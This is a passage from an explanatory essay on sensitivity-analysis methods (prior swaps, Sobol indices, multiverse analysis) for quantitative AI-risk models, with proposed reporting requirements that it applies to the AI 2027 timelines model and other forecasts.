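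*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) automates the comparison. The method raises the prior to a power slightly below or above 1, which weakens or strengthens it, and then does the same to the likelihood, the part of the model that carries the data. If changing the prior moves the posterior and changing the likelihood hardly does, the data are uninformative. If both move it, the prior and the data may conflict. The method usually needs no new model runs.

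But a uniform density raised to any power is still uniform, and all three priors in the toy model are uniform, so the method would show no sensitivity to them. Kallioinen and colleagues state this restriction and add that the method can't shift a distribution sideways or move the ends of its range. They also warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

### Swapping the distribution

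The direct way to test a prior is to replace it with another that the same knowledge supports. This test has two versions, which can give different results. The figures below and all the later tests leave out the trial.

| Prior on risk | What stays the same | Average risk | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.01% to 10% | (original) | 5.0% | 1.25 points |
| Log-uniform, 0.01% to 10% | The range | 1.4% | 0.36 points |
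| Log-normal | The 5th and 95th percentiles | 3.3% | 0.82 points |

The decision reverses if the modeller replaces the uniform prior with a log-uniform one that keeps only the range, but not if the replacement is a log-normal one that keeps the percentiles. The difference comes from small risks. Both the uniform and the log-normal priors put 5% of their probability below a risk of 0.51%, whereas the log-uniform puts 57% there. The modeller therefore needs to defend the claim that a risk below 0.5% is unlikely. If nobody can support that claim, the decision was a result of the original prior.

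Under the uniform prior, the government funds the programme if the trial produces at least two successes in ten, but under the log-uniform prior it needs at least eight. If the trial had produced between two and seven successes, the choice of prior would have determined whether the government funded the programme.

This test's reliability depends on which replacements the modeller tries. The test kept the 10% ceiling fixed, and a modeller who tried only the log-normal would have called the result robust.

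### Absurd inputs and break-even values

Another test is to enter a value that no one believes and see whether the output responds sensibly, as the Reddit user did by setting the starting time horizon in the AI 2027 model to 15 nanoseconds. A modeller can also check whether the output depends strongly on an input that should be irrelevant. According to *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019), such a dependence means the modeller has either learned something about the system or found a mistake in the concept or the code.

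The toy model passes the simple version of this test, because with a risk of one in a billion, the expected reduction is close to zero and the government refuses. So a model can handle every extreme value properly even when a prior determines its answer. Applying the test to the ends of the range is more informative. Lowering the floor on risk from 0.01% to one in a trillion has almost no effect under the uniform prior. Under the log-uniform prior, it cuts the expected reduction from 0.36 points to 0.10, even though no evidence could distinguish the two floors.

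An absurd-input test also requires agreement on what a sensible response would be. The AI 2027 forecasters thought the Reddit user should have changed two inputs instead of one.

Threshold analysis finds the input value that would reverse a decision. In 2003 guidance, the US Office of Management and Budget recommended it to regulators for benefits they can't quantify. In the toy model, with the other inputs unchanged, the government should refuse if average risk is below 2%, or if either the average reducible share or average effectiveness is below 20%. People can then argue about whether 2% is too high, which is easier than agreeing on a whole distribution.

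Each threshold assumes that the other inputs are right, so a result can be fragile even when every margin looks comfortable. Any one of the three averages has to fall by 60% to reverse the decision on its own, but a fall of just over a quarter in all three is enough. Threshold analysis also doesn't give the probability that an input is beyond its threshold, so the modeller again needs a prior to estimate it.

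### Letting the inputs move together

Multiplying the three averages is valid only if the inputs are independent, and they may not be. If AI is dangerous mainly because developers are careless, a high risk may go with a high reducible share, since carelessness can be fixed. If it is dangerous because control is technically very hard, a high risk goes with a low reducible share.

A modeller can find the highest and lowest expected reductions by making the link between risk and reducible share as strong as possible in each direction. With the uniform prior, the expected reduction is 1.67 points if the two rise together and 0.84 if one rises as the other falls, so the government funds the programme either way. With the log-uniform prior, the figures are 0.62 and 0.10. Under that prior, the government refused to fund the programme when the two inputs were independent, but it funds it when they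 rise together, even though each input's distribution is unchanged.

Verendel and Häggström's result on life elsewhere reversed in the same way when they linked their probabilities. *Bayesian Workflow* suggests starting with a plausible distribution for the outcome and using it to derive a joint prior for the inputs, which avoids combinations of inputs that nobody believes. But this requires an opinion about the outcome, which is what people dispute in a model of catastrophe.

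The test can't cover every possible link between inputs. Some inputs may be unrelated over most of their range and move together only at the extremes, and those extreme values contribute much of the average in a catastrophe model.

### Why changing one input at a time fails

Many modellers set every input to a central value, then move each in turn to its highest and lowest values while holding the others fixed. A cautious modeller might start the toy model at a risk of 1%, a reducible share of 10% and an effectiveness of 10%, which gives a reduction of 0.01 points. Raising risk to 10% makes it 0.1 points, and so does raising either the reducible share or effectiveness to 100%. All three results are far below the 0.5 points the government requires, so the modeller reports that the refusal is robust. But raising any two inputs together, which the modeller did not try, gives 1 point, twice the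 requirement.

The inputs interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Changing one input at a time never tests the combinations that would reveal these interactions. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* illustrates this by representing all possible combinations of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within a ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent ball fills only a quarter of 1% of the space.

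Saltelli and colleagues reviewed the sensitivity or uncertainty analyses in 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% of the papers failed to explore the space of inputs properly. They accept varying one input at a time only for models proven to be linear, which excludes models that multiply uncertain inputs together.

### Sobol indices

The usual remedy is to vary all the inputs at once and work out how much of the output's variance comes from each. For an output y and an input xᵢ, the first-order Sobol index is

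Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

The modeller fixes xᵢ at some value, averages y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of xᵢ. The index measures how much that average moves, as a share of the total variance. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) translates it as the fraction of variance that would disappear, on average, if someone could fix xᵢ. The total-order index adds every interaction that involves xᵢ:

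Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[y | all inputs except xᵢ]) / Var(y).

An input with a first-order sensitivity index near zero can still affect the result through interactions with other inputs. If its total-order index is zero, the modeller could fix the input anywhere in its range without changing the result.

In the toy model, each input has a first-order index of about 24% and a total-order index of about 43%. The first-order indices add up to 73%, and interactions account for the other 27% of the output variance.

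| First-order share of variance | Risk | Reducible share | Effectiveness | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Effectiveness from 40% to 60% | 42% | 42% | 2% | 15% |
| Log-uniform prior on risk | 48% | 6% | 6% | 39% |

In the second row, the modeller claims to know more about effectiveness. Average effectiveness is still 50% and the expected reduction is still 1.25 points, but effectiveness now looks unimportant. A Sobol index depends on the modeller's stated uncertainty, so an input can get a low score because it hardly affects the result or because the modeller was overconfident about it.

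The indices also take many model runs to compute. *sensobol* (2021), which describes software for computing them, notes that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Many models of catastrophe have skewed outputs. An input could also cause most of the variance without affecting the decision, if every value in its range led to the same choice. And the analysis doesn't test any assumption that the modeller didn't vary, as Saltelli and colleagues stress.

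### What 45% of the uncertainty means

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, applies this method to a model of AI improving its own software. In the model, progress accelerates indefinitely on fixed computing power only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power. Karthik Tadepalli, who built the model, drew values for six inputs 200,000 times, based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws.

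The output here is whether the explosion occurs, so an input's Sobol index measures the share of the uncertainty about that answer that learning the input exactly would remove. The index is 45% for the rate of efficiency progress, 11% for growth in research staff, and at most 2% for each of the other inputs. Learning all five inputs other than the efficiency rate would remove 24% of the uncertainty, and the remaining 31% comes from interactions between those five and the efficiency rate. The explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

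Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency would be more valuable than any other measurement. That ranking looks sound within the model, because the central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, while the capability condition is met by a wide margin. The 45% figure is less solid, because it depends on how wide a range is assumed for the efficiency rate.

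That range combines four published estimates. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year (in natural logarithms), and the fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 0.09. Tadepalli set the width of the distribution by averaging the error margins of the individual sources, so the thirteenfold disagreement between the highest and the lowest doesn't widen it. An approximate recalculation reproduces the published 45% and gives these results for other widths around the same median:

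| 95% range for efficiency progress, per year | Share of uncertainty | Draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 1.36 (half as wide in logarithms) | 25% | 53% |
| 0.42 to 2.02 (published) | 45% | 49% |
| 0.19 to 4.4 (twice as wide) | 60% | 47% |

The chance of an explosion hardly changes from the first row to the last, but the share attributed to efficiency more than doubles. A research funder could still rely on the order of priorities, but shouldn't treat the 45% as a property of AI development.

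The same caution applies to a low index. Growth in METR's time horizon has an index of zero in the paper, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36 a year based on the trend since 2023. The slower trend since 2019, about 1.3 a year, lies outside that range. Tadepalli has a reason to prefer the recent trend, which covers the period in which companies have used AI for research, but the index can't be used to test that preference. Tadepalli also says the 49% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input distributions were chosen to span the published evidence.

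### Testing the structure

The tests described so far change numbers inside one equation. Economists began testing the choice of equation in the 1980s, when Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis. A researcher estimates a relationship with every possible combination of control variables and calls it robust only if it is statistically significant every time. A sound result can fail this test because of one bad combination, so Xavier Sala-i-Martin later proposed a looser version that takes a weighted average across the models.

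Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, extended the idea to data preparation. They re-examined a published finding that fertility in the menstrual cycle affects women's reported religiosity, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had made five choices in preparing the data, such as which days count as fertile and whether someone who is "dating" counts as single. Steegen and colleagues listed the reasonable alternatives, many of them from the same researchers' other papers, and ran the analysis with all 120 consistent combinations. Only seven gave a significant result, although the published result had been significant with a p-value of 0.012.

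Registering the analysis in advance wouldn't have helped, as they note, because a researcher who commits to one arbitrary combination of choices still reports only that one. It is better to have fewer alternatives to begin with, for instance by asking a clearer question about relationships.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, add a way to display and test the results. They first list every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. They then plot the estimates in order of size and mark which choices produced each one. Finally, they compare the whole curve with curves from shuffled data in which the effect can't exist. They apply this to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Most of the 1,728 specifications pointed in the claimed direction, but only 37 gave statistically significant support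 for the claim.

A multiverse analysis of the toy model needs to vary only three choices: the shape of the prior on risk, the link between risk and the share of it that is reducible, and whether the programme can backfire. If it can backfire, its effectiveness ranges from −50% to 100%, which halves the average. The table shows the expected reduction in risk, in points, for all 12 combinations, with those that favour funding in bold.

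| | No link | Risk and reducible share rise together | One rises as the other falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | **1.25** | **1.67** | **0.84** |
| Uniform, can backfire | **0.63** | **0.83** | 0.42 |
| Log-uniform | 0.36 | **0.62** | 0.10 |
| Log-uniform, can backfire | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The decision is fragile by Leamer's test, because the results range from 0.05 to 1.67 and the government's requirement lies within that range. In the multiverse, the uniform prior favours funding in five of six versions and the log-uniform prior in one of six, so the shape of that prior contributes most to the fragility. The final step of Simonsohn and colleagues' method cannot be applied here, because it shuffles data and the model has none.

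Six of the 12 versions favour funding, but this share isn't the probability that the case for funding is right. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability", which arises because readers treat the most frequent result as the most credible. The share depends on which versions the modeller lists. Dropping the last column would raise it from 50% to 63% without adding any information about the programme.

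Rohrer and colleagues see a deeper problem in deciding which analyses to include. One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and found at most a small association with well-being. Another team disputed some of those choices, narrowed the question, and ran its own curve on the same data. It found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Combining different questions in one multiverse can make a result look fragile because the analyses measure different things. A multiverse of AI models that counted both extinction and disempowerment would have this problem. Gelman, one of Rohrer's colleagues on the paper, helped invent multiverse analysis, but the three now regard it mainly as a tool for criticism and advise against taking it too seriously as a way to find the right answer.

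Listing the known choices may also miss much of the variation in results. Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams identical survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the design choices Breznau and colleagues could identify explained very little of the spread. Some of the spread may again come from teams answering slightly different questions. Rohrer and colleagues report that in an earlier study of this kind, results varied much less once critics kept only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity.

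### The warning from climate economics

Passing or failing these tests doesn't always tell people what to do, as climate economists found when they disagreed about the tail of a distribution. A tail is thin if probability falls very fast as values become more extreme, as in a bell curve, and fat if it falls slowly, as in a power law.

Two probability curves for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide could both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. Beyond 3°C, one follows a bell curve and the other a power law.

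| Chance of warming above | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.5 million | 1.4% |

Measurements near the middle can't distinguish a thin-tailed curve from a fat-tailed one, and the extreme cases are too rare to count. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that if the tail is fat, and each loss hurts more as consumption approaches zero, the expected harm can be infinite. The calculation then implies that society should give up almost everything it has for a slight reduction in the risk. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He argued that a modeller has to cut the calculation off somewhere to get a finite answer, and that the cutoff can matter more than anything else in the model, including the discount rate that economists usually argued about.

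William Nordhaus, whose DICE model was the best-known target, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He argued that the infinite result holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are willing to pay without limit to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which they aren't for asteroids or other remote dangers. He also looked for catastrophes in his own model and found that they occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply with temperature, and governments kept failing to respond.

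The reply shows that a fat tail alone doesn't justify unlimited spending. But it replaces one unmeasured assumption with others about how people value ruin and how governments would act as ruin approached. Robert Pindyck argued in the same year that if the harm from lost consumption has a ceiling, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one, so the choice of tail alone doesn't determine whether spending should be higher or lower.

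Pindyck went further in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), calling such models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He mainly objected to the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output, which he said had no basis in theory or data at high temperatures. Weitzman had already published an alternative to the DICE damage function. At 2°C, both curves give a loss of about 1% of output. At 6°C, the loss is 8% with the DICE curve and 50% with Weitzman's. No society has lived through 6°C of warming, so no data could show which curve is more accurate.

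Pindyck later proposed asking experts directly how likely a catastrophic outcome is and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent it. This makes the judgement visible instead of burying it in the equation for a damage function. AI researchers have answered the first question for years, and their median answer has been 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

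## What should reviewers require?

Reviewers rarely have time to run every test in the previous section, and few authors will run tests that nobody asks for. The seven requirements proposed below come from the cases discussed so far, and no journal or funder has adopted them. They are meant for any paper, report or forum post that draws a conclusion from a quantitative model of AI risk.

1. A table of inputs that gives the range, distribution and source of each one. It labels every source as a measurement, a calculation, other people's judgement or the author's own guess.
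2. Runnable code, or a working spreadsheet, that reproduces the headline figure.
3. The value of each major input that would reverse the conclusion, and the smallest change that reverses it when all of them move together.
4. Results under two alternative priors for the inputs that matter most. One keeps the original range, and the other keeps the original 5th and 95th percentiles.
5. Results before data, meaning the output from the priors alone, with a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. If the model uses no data, the author says so beside the headline figure.
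6. Results under one alternative structure, such as a different equation, a different division into steps or a link between inputs.
7. Results for a second outcome variable that matters to the same decision.

The first two requirements are listed first because meeting them lets other people do the rest. The table gives rough guesses of the effort each requirement would take for someone who has already built a small simulation.

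| Requirement | Cost | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Input table | An hour or two | The career calculator credited forecasters with a 0.75% risk when their estimate was 25% |
| Runnable code | An hour, more for a large model | A graph for AI 2027 showed a curve that the model had not produced |
| Reversal values | An hour | Dickens's ranking for animals reverses if one guessed multiplier averages less than about 1.5 |
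| Two alternative priors | A few hours | A log-uniform prior raises the share of Jones's draws with zero spending from 33% to 82% |
| Results before data | Half a day | A uniform prior on how often life arises leads to "life starts easily" on almost any data |
| Alternative structure | Days or weeks | Chips can replace researchers in one of Whitfill and Wu's two versions but not in the other |
| Second outcome | Minutes if the model already produces it, otherwise a new study | Researchers expected machines to do every job 69 years after they could do every task |

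### What existing standards already ask for

Many rules of this kind exist. *Guidelines on reporting and assessing dynamic mathematical models of infectious diseases* (Chaturvedi, Bartz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 sets of guidance, 33 of them about health-economic models. More than 90% included clear parameter values and an account of their uncertainty among their criteria. Fair interpretation of results was a criterion in only 27% of the reporting guidelines and 38% of the tools for assessing quality.

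*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) sets out a 28-item checklist for economic evaluations of health measures. One item is almost the same as the proposed input table, since it covers all values, ranges, references and distributional assumptions. Under another, the author reports how uncertainty about inputs and analytic judgements affects the findings, but chooses which alternatives to try. The author also reports whether the model is public, but doesn't have to make it public. CHEERS is a standard for reporting, not for doing the work, so an author can fill in an item with "Not reported". The last four proposed requirements are stricter because the author has to run the analysis.

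*Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012) is modelling guidance from a joint task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and SMDM. It separates structural uncertainty from parameter uncertainty and recommends reporting the expected value of perfect information, which is how much a decision maker would gain on average by learning every unknown before choosing.

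In the previous section's toy model, the government needs an expected cut in risk of at least 0.5 percentage points, so its net gain from funding is the cut minus 0.5. Under the uniform prior, it funds the programme and expects a net gain of 0.75 points. If it could learn the true cut first, it would fund the programme only when the cut exceeded 0.5 points, and its expected net gain would rise to 0.88. The information is therefore worth 0.13 points. Under the log-uniform prior, the government declines to fund the programme and gains nothing, and the same information is worth 0.21 points. The value of the information also depends on the prior, so an author should report it under each one.

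*Model Transparency and Validation*, from the same task force, gives two ways to earn trust in a model: letting people see how it is built, and checking how well it reproduces reality. The proposed list mostly provides the first. Nobody can check a model of extinction against past extinctions, so the list instead requires the model's results before any data are used. The closest precedent for that requirement is in *Modelling for policy*, from a group that models neglected tropical diseases. One of the group's five principles is that modellers should state their results as testable hypotheses.

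Modellers in health research often skip the items that take the most work. They reported the uncertainty in their results for 11 of the 25 models covered in *Identifying best modelling practices for tobacco control policy simulations*, and provided source code for none. *Mathematical Modeling of the Transmission Dynamics of Clostridium difficile Infection and Colonization* found that most studies of this hospital infection varied their parameters, but none examined structural uncertainty about how the disease develops or spreads.

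*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) goes further than the proposed list by recommending that modellers vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations. Doing this for forecasts of irrigated land produced estimates that varied more than fivefold. The paper also warns against adding detail for its own sake. A US model of the risk from buried nuclear waste had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, yet one key input, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. AI forecasters are also tempted to add detail, and a reviewer who demands more analysis can make this worse. The list therefore requires one alternative structure, which can be simpler than the original, like Kwa's 8-parameter alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures Model.

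The nearest thing to a standard for AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps, which they tested mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main combinations of attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
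3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given level of the indicators.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

This procedure produces most of an input table. It can also produce claims that data could disprove. For example, a predicted tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks should be visible in yearly figures. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI is still too scarce for much of this checking. Few people are experts in both AI and a given danger, so the team is also exploring language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. An input table should clearly label estimates from language models, because Kauk's survey suggested that agreement among them may mean little.

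In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects to giving a single probability at all. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From those three, they might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But at least one of the six sides has a star and as many as four could, so the chance is somewhere between 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between the two is ignorance.

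Lohn applies this to AI by asking experts to divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would give 25% if asked for a probability, because a quarter of whatever evidence each has points to catastrophe. A government would want to know which of the two it was listening to. Lohn advises also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This takes little extra effort, and the answers could go next to each expert judgement in the input table. The extra figures would still be judgements, though, and an expert may find it no easier to put a number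 on ignorance than on catastrophe.

### Three models against the list

The table applies the requirements to a paper, a report and an online essay, using the versions discussed earlier. Jones's paper supports heavy spending on safety, the AI 2027 model supports short timelines, and Bates's essay argues that people overestimate the risk. Items marked "Unclear" need checking against the full publication.

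| Requirement | Jones on safety spending | AI 2027 timelines model | Bates's survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input table | Partly: the value of life has a source, but several ranges are judgements | Partly: METR measured the starting horizon, but most other inputs are estimates | Yes: 42 people's survey answers |
| Runnable code | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Reversal values | Yes: a rule shows when to spend nothing | Partly: in a later reply, for one input | Unclear |
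| Two alternative priors | Partly: a higher ceiling, but the same uniform shape | Yes: three sets of inputs, with medians from 2027 to 2032 | Partly: a version without the most extreme answers |
| Results before data | No: the average of the draws becomes a recommended budget | No: a Reddit user ran the test later | Partly: the inputs are openly opinions |
| Alternative structure | Unclear | Yes: two methods and several growth curves | Yes: a version with merged steps |
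| Second outcome | Partly: a version that gives future people some weight | No: one milestone | Partly: a second average, given in discussion |

The AI 2027 model does better on this list than its critics might expect, but it still contained errors that moved its median date by more than two years. Most of the requirements test assumptions, so an author can satisfy them even if the code is faulty. Critics found the errors in AI 2027 because the forecasters had published their code.

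Another limit is that no choice of prior would reveal the mismatch in Jones's model between ten years of benefit and one year of cost. To find it, a reviewer would have to compare costs and benefits in dollars, or ask for a version that treats time differently, which the sixth requirement permits but doesn't specify.

### Should such models inform decisions at all?

Some critics would say that better reporting doesn't address the main problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government has to justify costly rules to the people who bear the costs, and can't do so with a number that reasonable people may reject. They object only to using such forecasts for public policy, not to producing them as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them useful.

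They also argue that a good track record can't show that an estimate of a very small risk is accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of at least 10,000. The two would still have to make about 100 million forecasts before their scores reliably showed the difference under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a strong record on elections or wars can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the chance of extinction.

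Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the risk could also be high, and that the policies should do some good in that case too. This is a real gap in their test, which even fire insurance would fail, because the money is wasted if the house was never going to burn. Most homeowners buy it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a judgement about how a policy changes a risk they say nobody can estimate, and it needs the same justification as any other.

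Another reader raised a problem that directly affects Jones's model. To value safety work, a modeller has to estimate what the risk would be without it. This baseline is clear for asteroids, but AI companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that, so it's hard to say what a world without safety work would look like. An input table should at least define the baseline.

The AI 2027 forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their model as the "least bad" model of AI timelines available. They argued that publishing it showed where their dates came from and gave others something to criticise and improve. Lifland wanted more data behind it, but said that a model limited to inputs with good data would leave out factors that matter.

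One reader objected that if the forecasters had adjusted the inputs until the output felt right, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand, and that being the least bad model was no defence. Lifland conceded that they had probably done this to some extent, and that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason for distrust. But Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast back to 2028 in large part because of the model, so its output didn't only reflect what its authors already thought.

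Lifland was also reluctant to add a prominent warning that many inputs were judgements, because outsiders might conclude that the forecast was useless. That worry is understandable, but as the reader pointed out, omitting the warning invites more damaging criticism later. An input table is a better warning than a general disclaimer because it shows which inputs were measured and which were guessed.

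Lashkari criticised much of Jones's model but praised it as simple and transparent. He suggested extending it to catastrophes that people survive, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. He also urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. That advice has some force against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government that uses no model still sets a safety budget, and the budget reflects some view of the risk.

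The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones as long as people can tell whether the milestone has been reached, and the AI 2027 model forecasts a milestone. Their objection applies fully to Jones, who uses a probability of extinction to set public spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest a use of forecasts that both sides could accept. Planners would treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war without agreeing on its probability, and would choose which developments should make them think again. One example is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

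How far reviewers rely on a model should therefore depend on which of its conclusions hold up under the checks. Jones's recommended budget doesn't hold up when the prior is changed or the costs are corrected. The case for finding out what the next few billion dollars of safety research would achieve is much more robust, because people on both sides of the budget argument would want to know. So a model may still be a good guide to what to measure, even if it can't be used to set a budget.

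### Flattering checks, disputed judgements and missing reviewers

Authors could meet these requirements by choosing checks they expect to pass. Kim, Gurrin and Liew report the same complaint in health economics, where analysts can choose distributions arbitrarily and so manipulate them (*Choosing the Right Distribution When Performing Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*). The fourth requirement limits this by specifying what each replacement prior must keep, so whoever built the toy model couldn't report only the log-normal version.

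Alternative model structures are harder to specify, so the author shouldn't be the only person choosing them. A reviewer who has the code can choose one. Authors can also pay critics to look for errors. The AI Futures Project made two $500 payments, a small price for corrections that changed its forecast so much.

A second objection is that someone has to decide which alternatives are defensible, and people will disagree. They will, but analysts can't avoid the decision. Boshuizen and van Baal, in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, showed that when data are sparse, the usual ways of assigning distributions contain hidden priors that are less vague than analysts believe. The judgement is therefore in the model whether or not anyone has defended it. Reviewers can check that the justification for an alternative doesn't depend on the output, and ask whether they would accept that justification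 if the result had gone the other way. If author and reviewer still can't agree, the author can publish both results. Readers then know that the dispute is about, say, whether a risk below 0.5% is likely, which is a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

The hardest objection is that much of this work appears on forums and websites with no formal reviewer. Publishing it in journals wouldn't reliably solve the problem either. In a random sample of 100 recent papers on infectious-disease models, Chaturvedi and colleagues found only one that reported following a guideline. Husereau and colleagues cite a check of 50 articles that referred to the CHEERS reporting guideline, of which only 42% used it appropriately. They said in 2022 that its effect on the quality of reporting was still uncertain. Some articles misused it to score studies, which its authors strongly discourage. The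 same warning applies to the seven requirements here, because a model could meet six and still be untrustworthy if its failure on the seventh reverses its conclusion.

Habits can change, though. *State-transition and simulation-based modeling approaches for simulating the progression of dental caries* found comprehensive sensitivity analyses in 87% of economic evaluations of tooth decay, and widespread use of modelling guidelines in recent work. Saltelli and colleagues trust social norms of this kind more than formal rules. In AI, funders and contest organisers are well placed to start such norms, because they can ask for the list before paying for a model or awarding a prize. Sarma and colleagues also want permanent teams, based in several institutions and independent of the AI companies, to stress-test influential forecasts.

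The first three requirements would be a reasonable minimum for a forum post and would take perhaps half a day to meet. An input table with a link beside each number would have let any reader of the career calculator find its 33-fold error.
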